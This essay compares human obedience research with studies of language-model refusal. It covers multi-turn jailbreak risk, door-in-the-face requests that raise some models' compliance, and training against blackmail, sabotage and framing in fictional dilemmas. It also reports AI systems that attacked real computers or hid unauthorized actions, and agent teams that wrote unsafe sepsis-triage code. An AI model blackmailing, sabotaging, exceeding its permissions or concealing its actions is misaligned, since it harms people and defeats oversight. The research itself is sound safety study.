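Their method gives extra weight to the tokens of a refusal that matter most. It compares the model with a copy whose tendency to refuse researchers have removed. A token's own score, r, shows how much more likely the normal model is to write it. Its full score, G, also takes in the tokens after it:

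G_j = r_j + λ × G_(j+1)

Suppose "I" has an r of 0.2, "cannot" has an r of 1, and λ is 0.9. If the refusal ended there, "cannot" would get 1 and "I" would get 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, because "I" is also credited for the refusal it leads to.

The gain clearly transferred from single requests to conversations. The closest human result is Nemeth and Chiles's, in which a lone dissenter's influence on participants carried over to a second group. But those participants had someone else's example to learn from, so the two cases are similar only in their result.

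Li and colleagues also point out how risk builds up over a conversation. If the chance of a first harmful answer is at least p on every turn, the chance of at least one in T turns is no less than:

1 − (1 − p)^T

If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing on each turn, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten turns. In Milgram's procedure, each extra switch gave the participant another opportunity to refuse, and one successful refusal ended the session. A model's refusal usually leaves the user free to ask again, so a longer conversation makes failure more likely.

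### Does one refusal lead to another?

If refusing were a habit that grew stronger with use, a model that had just refused would be more likely to refuse again. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites an analysis of conversations in which testers tried to get harmful answers. They succeeded in 6.6% of the conversations that opened with a refusal and 54.7% of the others. But an opening refusal may only be a sign that the request was among the most obviously harmful, and the same doubt applies to early protests in Milgram's laboratory.

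To separate the two, Jordan ran an experiment based on the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. In the original 1975 study of people, 50% agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked for the smaller one directly. Later reviews found a much weaker effect, with correlations between .07 and .15.

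Each of the 60 small requests in the experiment asked a model to name the one institution of a certain kind that it thought best fitted a negative description. The large version of each request asked the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. Nine models responded to each small request ten times under each condition. The table shows how often they complied.

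| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After refusing the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
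| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Four Claude models became more willing after refusing the large request, as people do. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less willing, and the small changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. So only some models resembled people here, and only in the result.

The mechanism is uncertain in both people and models. Psychologists still disagree about whether people feel obliged to return a concession, feel guilty about refusing the first request, or find the second request small by comparison. Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with their own previous answer. A model that has declined to say that a ranking is objective can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself.

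These requests were for opinions, and complying with them did little harm. Requests from standard refusal tests, where complying would matter more, mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. With these, no model became significantly more willing to comply after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often. The type of content requested made a much bigger difference. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time.

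All of these conversations moved from a larger request to a smaller one, the reverse of escalation, so they can't show whether a model that refuses an early request holds out better as the requests get worse.

### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its chat apps. This is a last resort for when users persist with abusive or harmful requests after the model has tried several times to redirect them. Anthropic introduced it mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare.

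If a model can end a conversation, the user can't keep asking in it. The ability also gives the model explicit permission to stop, which seems to have made a large difference to the participants Caspar scanned. But a model that ends a conversation has normally refused several times already, so this doesn't show that the ability leads it to refuse anything it would otherwise have accepted. To show that, researchers would have to run the same escalating conversations with and without the ability.

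Ending a chat resembles walking out of an obedience experiment only in how it is described. The user can start a new conversation straight away, so ending the chat may not prevent the harm, just as leaving a firing squad at Józefów did not stop the killings.

### Do trained values carry over?

Moral identity predicts people's behaviour only weakly, and nobody has shown that strengthening it makes them refuse. With models, however, developers can change what is learned about values and measure the effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI with a goal could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

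The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for acting as it did, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering other kinds of situation.

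Training carried over better when the examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the AI giving thoughtful advice. These examples contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas but reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much, to around 1% or less. The model also did better in the broader audits. The result depended on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

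Stories about AIs behaving admirably, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved less when the AI in a scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This looks like an effect of identity, though the name may simply be a cue that appeared often in the model's training.

The finding that reasons worked better than examples of good behaviour alone resembles what the Oliners' rescuers remembered of their parents' explanations. But the mechanisms may have nothing in common, and the human evidence rests on old memories, while Kutasov and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training.

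Lindsey (2026), at the same company, judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training (training meant to make models act as their developers intend) "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

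The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training carried over poorly, and their successes were with older models in invented scenarios. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it came seven months later and drew on experience with newer models in real use. Together, the accounts suggest that teaching a model reasons helps in more situations than training it on example cases, though not reliably in all of them.

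Neither deals directly with refusing an order. The dilemmas tested whether the AI would do harm to reach its goal, without anyone ordering the harm. A model that avoids harm in that situation might still give in to a user who keeps pressing.

### Does it help to have other models object?

Two defiant peers had one of the strongest effects in Milgram's experiments. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, now often work in teams, where they might keep each other in check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine Claude agents, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

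In one task, they had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95% of cases to be caught at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. This was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. With treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, the average cost would be at least:

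(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

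The researchers then tested ways to close the gap. Giving the agents a group chat did not reliably help. Neither did having them review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, helped more, though unevenly. The most dependable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

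The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference shrank to four points. But the Claude model that labelled the behaviours in the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

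This closely resembles what Beaman's students learned about bystanders, and there is some evidence that the mechanism is also similar in the sepsis task. The safety lead's success is also similar to the cases of the many rescuers who began helping because someone asked them. Being the one asked evidently has a different effect from sharing responsibility with seven others.

The resemblance to Milgram's rebels is superficial. A reviewer who asks for changes is doing an assigned job, while the rebels openly refused to do theirs, and nobody had ordered the agents in these teams to cause harm. A safety lead is more like the second experimenter who ordered Milgram's participants to stop, because both have authority. The weak results for chat and review therefore don't show that models would ignore another agent that openly refused to continue.
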